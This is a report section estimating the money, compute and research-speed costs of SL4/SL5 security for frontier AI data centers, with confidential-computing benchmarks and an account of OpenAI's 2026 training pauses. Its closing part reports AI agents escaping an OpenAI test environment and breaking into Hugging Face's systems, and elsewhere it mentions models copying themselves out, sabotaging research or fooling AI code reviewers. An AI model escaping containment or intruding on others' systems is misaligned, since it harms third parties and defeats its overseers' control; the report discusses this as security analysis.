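The estimate of one-time costs, however, could be too low. Nobody has built a data center to this standard, and a first attempt may need expensive redesigns. If the shielding in the halls failed its tests, redoing it could cost more than the whole low budget.

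### Is money the smaller part of the burden?

The largest technology companies could afford either budget. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four planned to spend up to about $740 billion. The one-time premium on a single $50 billion campus would be about 0.2 percent of this total in the low budget and 1.3 percent in the high one.

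The comparison fits Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't belong to any of the four companies and have to raise money from investors or earn it from customers. It also assumes that a company protects only one campus. If all four applied the high budget's 20 percent premium to everything they planned to spend in 2026, it would cost them about $148 billion. The claim that money hardly matters therefore holds only if a developer can keep its most dangerous models, and the work that needs their weights, in a small part of its infrastructure.

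Even a developer with plenty of money can't always improve its security quickly. The high budget pays for 1,000 security engineers, but few people understand both AI hardware and the methods of state intelligence services. Higher pay would attract some of them from other companies or government, but developers couldn't train new ones in time for a project that starts this year. If several developers strengthened their security at once, they would mostly be bidding for the same people.

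Construction has a similar shortage. According to Plante Moran, everyone who works on building a SCIF must be a US citizen, and some need security clearances, which limits the choice of contractors. A private developer certifying its own building under the draft SL5 standard might relax these rules, but it would then be less sure that nobody had planted a device. The developer would also compete for experienced builders with defense contractors, which generally have four to five years to bring their SCIFs up to a revised government standard, according to Area Development.

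TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China may delay shipments of generators, transformers and other components as AI becomes more important. Whether or not that happens, a developer worried about sabotage already has a reason to avoid Chinese parts. Other suppliers charge more, and the delay in finding one might be a bigger problem than the price.

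Delay can cost more than the security itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over the center's life, or over 5 percent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a year's delay to the 1.3-gigawatt campus would cost more than $6.5 billion, about three times the low five-year security budget and nearly half the high one. The Carnegie model concerns data centers that wait for permits and power, but a finished building that can't open because its shielded racks haven't arrived would also earn nothing.

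A developer can avoid much of this delay by planning the security before construction begins. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on interviews with and input from 21 experts, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Some features are impossible to add later. But a developer that plans early may pay for protection it never needs. In the illustrative low budget, that would waste $1.26 billion, less than a fifth of the estimated cost of opening the campus a year late. In the high budget, it would waste $9.9 billion, a risk worth taking only if the developer thought it would quite likely need SL5, or expected that starting on security late would delay the campus by well over a year.

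## How much computing power does it use up?

The budgets for the $50 billion campus leave out the computing power that security uses up on chips the developer already owns. Confidential computing is the only large part of that loss with published benchmarks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, well-tuned software usually loses 1 to 8 percent of its speed when running finished models. Training loses more, 10 to 30 percent in the published tests. None of those tests used more than eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

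### How a chip hides data from its own host

An accelerator gets its commands and data from an ordinary processor, called the host. Confidential computing has to protect the work on both chips, and the traffic on the wires between them, from whoever controls the machine.

The protection begins with a hardware root of trust, a private key that Nvidia fuses into each accelerator during manufacture and that no software can read. The accelerator then starts up using only firmware (its built-in control software) that Nvidia has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

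The next step is attestation, in which the accelerator produces a signed report on its identity and settings, the host processor produces one on the software it has loaded, and a verification service compares both with known good values. If they match, the developer can release the key that decrypts the model's weights. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

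The host needs an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory even the host's operating system can't read. The accelerator can't read that memory either, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator fetches the data from there and decrypts it, and results return the same way. The accelerator works on the data unencrypted, behind access controls that keep the host out.

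A large model also needs several accelerators, which exchange partial results over fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) encrypt the data they send over these links, but Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) do not.

### Where the time goes

Three studies from mid-2026 measured these steps on Blackwell by running the same work with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s and changed only the protection. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) worked mainly with B300s and a smaller Blackwell chip. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) compared eight B300s with eight H200s.

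All six work for confidential-computing companies, and Verma and Drean's firm, Tinfoil, sells inference that runs this way. This gives them some reason to want low overhead figures, but they don't work for Nvidia, and they published many high figures too.

| Operation | Protection off | Protection on | Chip | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication, trillion operations per second | 1,574 | 1,570 | B300 | Yin and Wang |
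| Sending the accelerator one command | 3.45 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds | B200 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Copying data from host to accelerator | 55.5 GB per second | 11.3 GB per second | B300 | Yin and Wang |
| Short message between accelerators | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | B200 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Bulk transfer between accelerators | Full speed | 11–18% slower | B200 | Asad and Grunseid |

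The arithmetic itself is almost free. Nearly all the loss comes from moving commands and data across a protected boundary.

Protection adds 12 microseconds to each command, and a model may need many commands for every step in which it produces new tokens. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a step took about 185 commands. Protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51, and output fell by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, recording cut the time for a protected step from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

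Protection also slows copies between the host and the accelerator. AI software normally starts a copy and carries on with other work while it finishes. Yin and Wang found that under protection, the program has to wait for the copy, and copies that would normally run in parallel run one at a time. Each copy also takes roughly 330 microseconds to set up, however little data it carries. After every step, the host has to read back a few hundred bytes of new tokens, and the accelerator can sit idle while it does.

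Most of the delay that protection adds between accelerators seems to come from setting up each exchange rather than from encryption, so faster encryption wouldn't remove it. In Verma and Drean's comparison, protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell, which encrypts its links, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't. Encryption also means that Blackwell's accelerators have to add up some results themselves, because the switch that normally does this can't add encrypted data.

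### Running a finished model on one chip

The most widely quoted figures come from the H100 and are now mostly of historical interest. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a performance loss below 7 percent for most typical queries, and close to zero for large models and long sequences. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a much more demanding case, in which one H100 repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. Throughput, the amount of work finished per second, was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, which means that protection reduced it by 31 to 41 percent.

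*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a more recent test on the same chip, with results in between. Requests took about 21 percent longer for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) and 27 to 30 percent longer for one with 30 billion. Measured losses on this one type of chip therefore range from almost none to two fifths, depending on the job and the software.

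Blackwell results vary just as widely. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured a loss of 1.1 percent when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the connection to the host mostly idle, and 13 to 28 percent when the chip was fully occupied. These were mostly single runs, so small differences between them mean little, but changing one software setting had a large effect. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss fell from 21 percent to 9 percent when the program stopped trying to overlap copies that could no longer overlap.

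Asad and Grunseid report a bigger improvement. Standard software lost 34 to 39 percent on one B200, while software with several fixes usually lost about 1 percent or less. The main fix moves the waiting onto a separate thread, so the program can prepare the next step while it waits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first test used a model with 8 billion parameters and the second used one with 72 billion, and large models tend to lose less anyway. But they also report that on a single chip the fixes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, so the software probably accounts for most of the difference.

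### Several chips, and Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, a loss of 2 percent, but its own table shows an average throughput loss of 3.9 percent. Nvidia ran a model with 397 billion parameters on B300s under 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 percent, and only two of the 14 results matched the advertised figure.

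The independent results closest to this test broadly agree with it. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on eight B200s and found a loss of about 3 percent in their main test, which they repeated five times in each of two sessions. In the test with the same prompt length, answer length and number of requests as one of Nvidia's, they lost 5.2 percent, compared with Nvidia's 6.3 percent. When they split the model across four chips instead of eight, the loss in their main test fell to 1.5 percent because fewer chips took part in each exchange. The four chips still delivered 94 percent of the output of eight.

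Results are far worse with unadapted software. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on eight B300s using a popular serving program without special fixes. With one request at a time, the delay between tokens more than doubled, and throughput fell to 52 percent of its normal level. With 32 simultaneous requests and long prompts, throughput fell to 70 percent.

The low figures for lost computing power, including Nvidia's, come from model-serving software that engineers had already modified. Nvidia says on its product page that customers can move any model into protected mode without changing code, which may be true of a customer's own application. A frontier developer has the engineers to modify the serving software for its main products, so it could expect similar losses there, but the figures are a poor guide to losses in its experimental code.

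### Why large jobs lose less

Much of the slowdown is a fixed amount of time per step, so the percentage slowdown is smaller when each step contains more arithmetic. If protection adds 2 milliseconds per step, a 4-millisecond step takes 50 percent longer and a 40-millisecond step takes 5 percent longer. Verma and Drean found that on a single H200, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 8 percent of its throughput and one with 70 billion lost 1 percent.

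Long inputs reduce the loss for the same reason. A model processes its prompt in one large calculation, which takes few commands for the amount of work done. On one B300, a model with 31 billion parameters lost 22 percent of its throughput with 128-token prompts and 128-token answers, but 11 percent with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

A model's total size can mislead, though, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The 30-billion-parameter model in the 2026 H100 test uses about 3 billion at a time, which may be why it lost more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

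Long inputs can also increase the loss if engineers split each layer of the model across several chips, because the chips then exchange more data for every extra token they read. In a simplified setup, Asad and Grunseid found that the loss on such a model rose from 9 percent with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent with prompts of about 32,000. On another model, which they had arranged to avoid most of these exchanges, the loss fell from 11 percent to 2 percent.

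Jobs with many small transfers slow down the most, and research often involves such jobs. In Verma and Drean's tests, sending every command separately instead of replaying a recording added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the delay. They mention that tools for studying a model's internal workings have had to run this way. Under the draft SL5 standard, such work on covered models must be done inside a weight enclave, on protected chips. The researcher in the earlier example might therefore lose a third of her chip's speed or more. Her experiment uses few chips compared with a training run, so the loss would have little effect on the company as a whole, but she would notice the slowdown.

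### Training

Training requires much more communication between chips, which have to combine their gradients at every step before they can go on.

In an early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protection made training many times slower. Nvidia hadn't yet released drivers for protected training on several chips, so the researchers imitated it on H100s with their own encryption code. With four chips, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019. The chips combined their results in 142 rounds per step, and each round required several encryptions and decryptions. When the researchers bundled the data into fewer, larger rounds, GPT-2 XL still took about three times as long as it did without protection.

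Tests on real protected hardware have since given much lower figures. Asad and Grunseid report how much longer each step takes. In the table, their figures are converted to lost throughput so they can be compared with Verma and Drean's results.

| Training job | Chips | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
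| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 8 B200s | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning all weights | 8 B300s | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning a small add-on | 8 B300s | 30% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning all weights | 8 H200s | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning a small add-on | 8 H200s | 32% | Verma and Drean |

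Training follows a similar pattern to inference. Calculating with 8-bit numbers, or training only a small add-on to the model, reduces the arithmetic in each step but not most of the communication and setup around it. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the performance lost in training to encrypted traffic between chips and regard it as a hardware limit, so better software may recover less of the loss than it does for inference.

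Lee and colleagues' emulation clearly overstated the problem for today's chips. The newer percentages all come from a single server, however, so they can't be applied directly to a frontier training run. A large run connects thousands of servers through a network, and the chips in different servers normally send data straight to the network equipment, bypassing the host. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this direct route. Data has to go from the accelerator to its host, across the network to another host, and on to the second accelerator, crossing the slow encrypted path at both ends. In Yin and Wang's tests, that path ran at about a fifth of its normal speed. Neither study measured how much this slows training across servers, but the loss could easily exceed the loss within a single server.

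Two developments could reduce the overhead. A newer standard lets the host and accelerator exchange encrypted data directly, without a bounce buffer. But the processor, accelerator and any switch between them must all support it, and the machines in these tests lacked the necessary support. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 accelerators in one protected rack, so more traffic would stay on fast links. Nvidia promises "near-unencrypted performance" for it but gives no measurements on its product page.

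Faster chips alone don't reduce the loss. The same software lost about 10 percent on the smaller Blackwell chip that Yin and Wang tested and about 26 percent on the B300, because the B300 does arithmetic faster but doesn't transfer data any faster. VentureBeat lists Rubin as 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor at inference arithmetic, with links between accelerators twice as fast. If those figures hold in practice, Rubin will also need faster commands and copies to keep its losses down.

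### SL5 asks for more than these chips provide

All these figures are for the overhead of the protection Nvidia sells today, which still depends on the host processor and doesn't cover physical attacks. An attacker who breaks the Intel or AMD protection may therefore be able to reach the weights. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues would require an accelerator to resist tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data, and perhaps to erase that data if it detects an attack.

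Guarded rooms and shielded racks would make it harder to reach the chips, but they wouldn't help if someone had altered a chip before delivery, and they wouldn't remove the dependence on the host. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't have to trust the host processor. Developers can't yet buy an equivalent Nvidia chip.

Yin and Wang also found that they could verify the individual accelerators in a shared B300 server, but not the software that controls the switch between them. Nvidia offers another mode for AI companies that run their own dedicated machines. According to Nvidia's documentation, this mode excludes the owner of the infrastructure but still requires trusting the AI company's own host software and administrators. It would therefore do little against an administrator working for a foreign state, one of the threats SL5 is meant to address.

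A chip that fully met the draft might be slower, since it would have to check signatures on all its code and perhaps the order of operations. It might also be faster if it no longer had to send data through the bounce buffer. RAND's SL5 benchmark also includes deliberate noise and delays, which none of these studies tested.

Protection also makes performance harder to improve. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode turns off the detailed timing tools engineers use to find slow code, because an attacker could learn secrets from the same measurements. Engineers can tune their programs on unprotected chips first, but some slowdowns appear only when protection is on.

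### Losses outside the chip

A benchmark compares a working machine's performance with and without protection. It leaves out machines that aren't working and extra machines a company needs only because it has split its network. No comparable measurements of these losses exist, so the figures below are illustrations.

The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical testing. Suppose each chip is out of service for three days a year for inspection, and for four hours a month while staff install security patches, restart the machine and repeat the attestation. That comes to 120 hours a year, or 1.4 percent of the chip's time. The loss could be greater in a training run, where one missing server can hold up thousands of others. A developer can keep spares, but they sit idle until they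 are needed.

Splitting the network may use up more computing power. Chips in a weight enclave can't take on work from the outer network when it is busy, and moving them would mean wiping, reconnecting and perhaps inspecting them again. If 30,000 of a company's 100,000 chips are in enclaves, and a fifth of those are idle at any moment while work is waiting elsewhere, the company loses the use of 6,000 chips, or 6 percent of its total. It also needs separate chips to serve its public products, and will use some of the outer network's capacity for trial runs with weaker models before the real experiment can start.

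Shielding takes power and space. It makes cooling harder because air, coolant and electricity have to enter the rack through openings that don't let radio signals out. If the extra cooling used 2 percent of a site's electricity and the site couldn't get more, the site would have to run about 2 percent fewer chips. Confidential computing doesn't add to this problem, since Asad and Grunseid found that it didn't increase the power the chips drew.

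The requirement to keep each enclave in one facility could outweigh all of this. A developer with 100,000 chips at one site and 50,000 at another might be able to train a model on all of them in 90 days. If the run had to stay at the larger site, it would take 135 days, assuming that speed is proportional to the number of chips. The developer could still use the other 50,000 chips for other work, so it wouldn't lose a third of its computing power, but it would get its best model 45 days later. The requirement wouldn't slow the run for a developer whose largest site is already big enough for it.

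### A cluster of 100,000 chips

The next table converts three levels of loss into chips and days for a training run that would take 90 days on 100,000 unprotected chips. A 2 percent loss matches Nvidia's headline figure for inference. A 7 percent loss is near the top of Nvidia's table, and 20 percent is close to what Verma and Drean measured when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights.

| Loss of throughput | Equivalent chips lost | Extra days with the same chips | Extra chips needed to finish in 90 days |
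|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1.8 | 2,041 |
| 7% | 7,000 | 6.8 | 7,527 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 22.5 | 25,000 |

Dividing 90 days by the share of speed that remains gives the new total. At a 20 percent loss, 90 divided by 0.8 is 112.5 days, or 22.5 extra days. Making up for the loss takes more chips than the number lost because protection slows the added chips too.

For training, the lower rows are more realistic than the first. If the losses Asad and Grunseid found for 16-bit training and for the mixture of experts applied to the whole cluster, the run would take 10 to 12 days longer. Separate losses also compound. Losing 12 percent to confidential computing, 1.4 percent to inspection and patching, and 2 percent to cooling leaves 85 percent of the original capacity and adds about 16 days. Slow traffic between servers would add more time.

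If a developer made up for the lost computing power by expanding a $50 billion campus in proportion, a 2 percent loss would cost about $1 billion to replace, a 7 percent loss about $3.8 billion and a 20 percent loss $12.5 billion. The last figure is more than all the one-time security spending in the high budget, so a developer planning to train under SL5 may have more to gain from faster encrypted communication than from cheaper buildings.

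## How much would it slow researchers down?

No one has published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow AI research, and the main expert studies and polls on these levels don't give a percentage. Simple arithmetic with plausible delays gives a loss of roughly 15 to 40 percent. The result depends on how long researchers wait, how much of their work becomes harder, and whether they can do something useful while waiting.

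### What takes longer

Approvals are the most obvious delay. When an operation on the weights needs two people's approval, the draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires at least one of them to be a custodian with SenL-5 clearance.

Researchers could face long waits if there are only a few custodians and they are busy. Suppose requests arrive at random and take half an hour to check on average, though some take much longer. With a single custodian, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of half an hour if the custodian is busy half the time, and four and a half hours at 90 percent. A developer could avoid much of this delay by employing more custodians than it seems to need, but each extra custodian is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

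Some experiments would never happen, because their results are too large for the bandwidth cap or because nobody would approve the access their code needs. A company that tracked only how long researchers wait would miss this loss.

Restrictions on software begin well below SL5. At the third level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for algorithmic secrets, the company audits outside software, fixes the versions its staff can use and bans removable drives. The fourth level bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's systems. A frontier developer can run its own model behind the air gap, so this rule would hurt it less than it would hurt most companies. It would still lose other suppliers' tools unless the suppliers agreed to install them behind the air gap, and some ordinary programs don't work without an internet connection. Engineers could write replacements, but new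 internal tools may contain flaws that years of public use would have exposed.

A developer can find some of these problems early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay for chief information security officers, suggests recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a substitute for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Engineers could also try a secure way of accessing the weights, complain about it, and go back to the old way while the security team improves it. A developer that waits until the threat is urgent will have to use whatever is ready.

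Compartmentalization reduces discussion between teams. If a company divides 100 researchers into five equal compartments, each person can talk freely to 19 colleagues instead of 99. This probably overstates the loss, because people mostly talk to those working on similar problems. But a researcher who never hears about a failed experiment in another compartment may repeat it.

The higher levels also affect life outside the office. At the fourth level, staff can work remotely only from approved locations, and the company reviews their publications and has a policy on their social media use. It also makes them take vacations and rotate jobs so that colleagues can notice anything irregular. The fifth level ends remote work on algorithmic secrets, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. The rules allow no exceptions even when systems fail, so a broken approval system could leave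 a whole team idle. Some researchers would accept this because they think the work is important, but others would leave for a company with fewer rules and take what they know with them.

### Two ways to calculate the slowdown

A delay that comes once per experiment has a simple effect:

slowdown = waiting time ÷ (normal cycle time + waiting time)

A research cycle runs from planning an experiment to understanding its result. If a cycle normally takes five days and security adds one day of waiting, each cycle takes six days, and the researcher completes about 17 percent fewer cycles in the same time.

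The same wait does far more damage to short experiments, as the table shows for eight-hour working days.

| Normal cycle | Slowdown from one hour of waiting | Slowdown from one day of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 89% |
| 1 day | 11% | 50% |
| 5 days | 2% | 17% |
| 30 days | 0.4% | 3% |

This formula applies when a researcher needs one result before she can choose the next experiment and has nothing else to do while she waits. If she works on another project for half of each waiting day, she gets five and a half days of work out of every six, and the slowdown falls to 8 percent. But ten experiments that must run in sequence still take 60 days instead of 50. Working on other projects therefore helps a company's total output more than it speeds up a result the company urgently needs.

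Security can also make the work itself slower. The formula for this is:

slowdown = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + share of work affected × (time multiple − 1))

If 40 percent of a researcher's work takes twice as long, a ten-day job takes 14 days, and her output per day falls by 29 percent. This calculation applies to tasks that take up her own time, such as coding without her usual tools or reducing a large recording to a small summary. She can't make up for the delay by working on a parallel project, because she is already busy.

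Both kinds of delay can affect the same experiment. If 40 percent of a five-day cycle takes twice as long, the cycle grows to seven days, and a day of waiting makes it eight. Researchers then complete about 38 percent fewer cycles in the same time. These inputs are illustrative, and a developer could replace them with its own figures by timing a few teams before and after a rule change.

The formulas show how quickly researchers finish experiments, which isn't quite the same as how quickly AI improves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks computing power for experiments is one of the main drivers of better algorithms, perhaps the most important. If a company always has more approved experiments than chips to run them on, a day's delay to one experiment lets another go first. Progress then slows by less than the formulas suggest, although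 the company may be testing its second-best ideas.

Greenblatt also thinks research labor is hard to parallelize and that each additional employee tends to be somewhat less productive. If he is right, a company whose researchers slowed down by 29 percent couldn't fully recover by hiring 40 percent more of them, even though 1.4 times as many people working at 0.71 times the speed would nominally do about the same amount of work.

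### Evidence from software and biology

At many software companies, a change advisory board from outside the team that wrote a change must approve it before it goes live. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a software research program owned by Google, reports that outside approval is associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that a more formal outside process is associated with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes similar results from *Accelerate*, a book by the program's founders. Companies in their data that required outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered more slowly from failures.

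DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to put many changes into one large release, which is riskier than several small ones. AI researchers could likewise submit 20 variations of an experiment together to avoid waiting for a signature on each one. The reviewer would have more code to understand at once, and all 20 variations might contain the same mistake.

Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* draws on six years of work and data from more than 31,000 professionals, but the data are survey answers and the results are correlations. Companies often add approvals after a series of failures, as DORA points out, so poor performance may cause some of the approvals. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports no correlation between sending every change to a board and better results, but a strong correlation between effective change management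 and system availability. This suggests that the design of the process matters more than whether one exists.

A bigger problem with applying DORA's findings on failures to SL5 is that the surveys counted failed changes. Those usually get noticed, but a spy's change is supposed to work normally while it leaks data, so the surveys don't show whether outside approval stops spies. The findings on delay are more relevant, since an engineer has to wait whether the reviewer is looking for bugs or sabotage. However, they concern software delivery and don't give a percentage that we could apply to research.

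DORA recommends having a colleague review each change, automating the tests, and saving closer scrutiny for riskier changes. A developer could do this for much of the code on its outer network, but it would be harder for operations on the weights because the draft standard requires a custodian's approval. DORA's 2019 report also links a well-designed approval process to less burnout, so the process a developer chooses may affect morale as well as speed.

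Research on dangerous pathogens is a comparable case because its rules, like SL5, were meant to stop theft and misuse. The US tightened these rules in 2002. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted the research papers produced per million dollars of funding before and after that year.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
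|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not covered by the rules | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Papers per dollar fell even in research the rules didn't cover. Relative to that decline, they fell by about 73 percent for anthrax and 34 percent for Ebola. These figures can't be used to estimate how much SL5 would slow researchers down, because they measure papers per dollar rather than research speed. Funding also grew sharply after the September 2001 attacks, and the total number of papers rose. *Pathogen Security* warns that the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research, so the rules may explain only part of the fall. The results suggest that research under tight security can keep growing if its funding increases greatly.

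### What the experts were asked

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden at each level in words, and expect security to conflict more with productivity for algorithmic secrets than for weights. Their panel was much better qualified to judge attacks than to estimate a slowdown. Of the 20 participants, the study lists one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others specialized in security engineering, security leadership, hardware or human spying.

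*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race to automate AI research, includes results from two small polls at AI security events. In the November 2024 poll, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no AI company would successfully adopt SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government helped. Only six respondents thought a government could bring an entire frontier AI effort up to SL5 in less than six months, even if it made AI security its top defense priority and budgeted more than $100 billion, while 15 disagreed.

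These answers concern how long it would take to reach SL5, not how much the security would slow research. A developer could reach SL5 in six months and then work at half its old pace, or take two years and lose little speed afterwards. The other poll, of about ten people in January 2025, covered spies, sabotage and AI models escaping from their data centers, but not the effect of security on research speed.

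Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027, enemy sabotage will be slowing the leading US company by 5 percent and its Chinese rival by 40 percent. He expects both sides to isolate their networks and restrict what staff may know, but doesn't separately estimate how much these security measures would slow research.

Comparing researchers' productivity on similar work under both sets of rules would give a better estimate. The SL5 Task Force plans to benchmark productivity in its prototype, which could provide the first such comparison. The results would be more convincing if participants used a frontier model and worked in the prototype for months, since people get faster as they learn a new system but may also tire of it.

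### Would safety research suffer more?

Safety researchers study whether a model will behave dangerously and how to prevent it. Much of this work is testing the most capable model available. They try to make it misbehave, retrain it to see what changes, or check whether a weaker model can catch it cheating. Nobody has a general theory that reliably predicts how a new model will behave, so results from an older one may not carry over. These researchers therefore need broad access to the models that a security team most wants to restrict.

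Researchers who work on making models more capable can often start with small models in the outer network and use the weight enclave only for ideas that look promising. Suppose 60 percent of a safety team's work and 20 percent of a capabilities team's work moves into the enclave, where it takes twice as long. In a year, the safety team would get 38 percent less done than before, and the capabilities team 17 percent less.

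The shares in this example are invented, and the real difference could be smaller. Capabilities researchers also fine-tune the newest models and run large training jobs, which have to take place in an enclave. Some safety research is theoretical or works well enough on small models. Researchers who only need to query a covered model could probably do so from the outer network, as long as the answers fit under the bandwidth cap. Work that requires changing a model or examining its internals would be delayed most.

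The draft standard would make work harder for outside safety researchers. Universities and independent testers couldn't reach a covered model over the internet. They would have to visit a secure site with an escort or send their tests to the company's employees to run. Capabilities research would lose much less, because companies already do most of it in secret with their own staff.

Stronger security would help some safety projects, however. Thiergart and colleagues point out that defenses against spies largely overlap with defenses against an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside computers or sabotage research. Researchers studying how to contain such a model could test their methods on a strongly isolated system. A company could also review safety experiments first, which would shorten their wait but not reduce the extra work of writing code for the enclave.

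Nothing published compares how much security would slow safety research and capabilities research. The argument that safety research would slow more is fairly strong for work that needs access to the weights and weaker for other work. If security slowed both equally, a company would reach each new level of capability later, having done the same amount of safety research. The danger is that capabilities keep advancing while the safety team waits for access.

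### When AI models do the research

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can work behind the air gap without commuting, escorts or background checks. Compartments may also be less of a problem for them. A company can give each compartment its own copy of an agent and delete what the copy has learned when the project ends, which the company can't do with a person. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access could reveal secrets to an employee who isn't authorized to know them. The company therefore has to keep the copies separate, so no agent can combine ideas from across the company.

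The agents would also need supervision. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to later versions of the standard. They also warn that attackers may plant code designed to fool AI systems that review software, which makes automated code review riskier.

The same delay slows research by a larger percentage when the work itself is faster. Suppose agents do in four hours what used to take a researcher 40. Waiting an hour for approval would have slowed the researcher by 2 percent, but it slows the agents by 20 percent. Agents can also work through nights and weekends, when many reviewers are at home. A request submitted at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours if the reviewer returns at 9 a.m. on Monday.

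The effect is smaller for experiments that need a lot of computing time. In a five-day cycle with three days of computing and two of human work, agents ten times as fast as people would shorten the cycle to 3.2 days. Adding a one-day wait would then slow the work by 24 percent, compared with 17 percent when people do it. Agents can also switch between projects more easily than people can, so a company with enough approved experiments could keep its chips busy, though it would still have to wait for the result of any particular experiment.

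How much progress these delays lose depends on how much automation speeds up research. Dean's scenario forecasts that, with AI help, a fictional leading US company will make AI progress twice as fast as it would without that help in December 2026, and 25 times as fast by August 2027. At the higher speed, a full day's stoppage would lose as much progress as 25 days of unassisted research. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's SL5 proposal, concludes that there is good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but that the effect of this automation on the pace of AI is less well understood.

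Dean expects automation to let the leading US company reduce the number of employees with access to its most important recent secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 a year later. Far fewer people would then need vetting or be able to leak secrets. But if each of the 100 checked 20 requests a day, together they could approve at most 2,000 a day. The company would then have to limit the number of experiments that need human approval, let one approval cover many experiments, or trust its AI models to approve some.

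## What have OpenAI and Anthropic found when tightening their own security?

No developer has worked under SL5, so the closest to direct evidence comes from two companies that tightened parts of their security in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI stopped its most advanced reinforcement learning twice, for two weeks in the summer and 6 to 11 days in September. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic built small isolated environments to learn how much they would slow its work but has not published results.

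### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.

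According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its workloads (training runs, tests and other computing jobs) one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns, and that its other research and its work on customer products continued.

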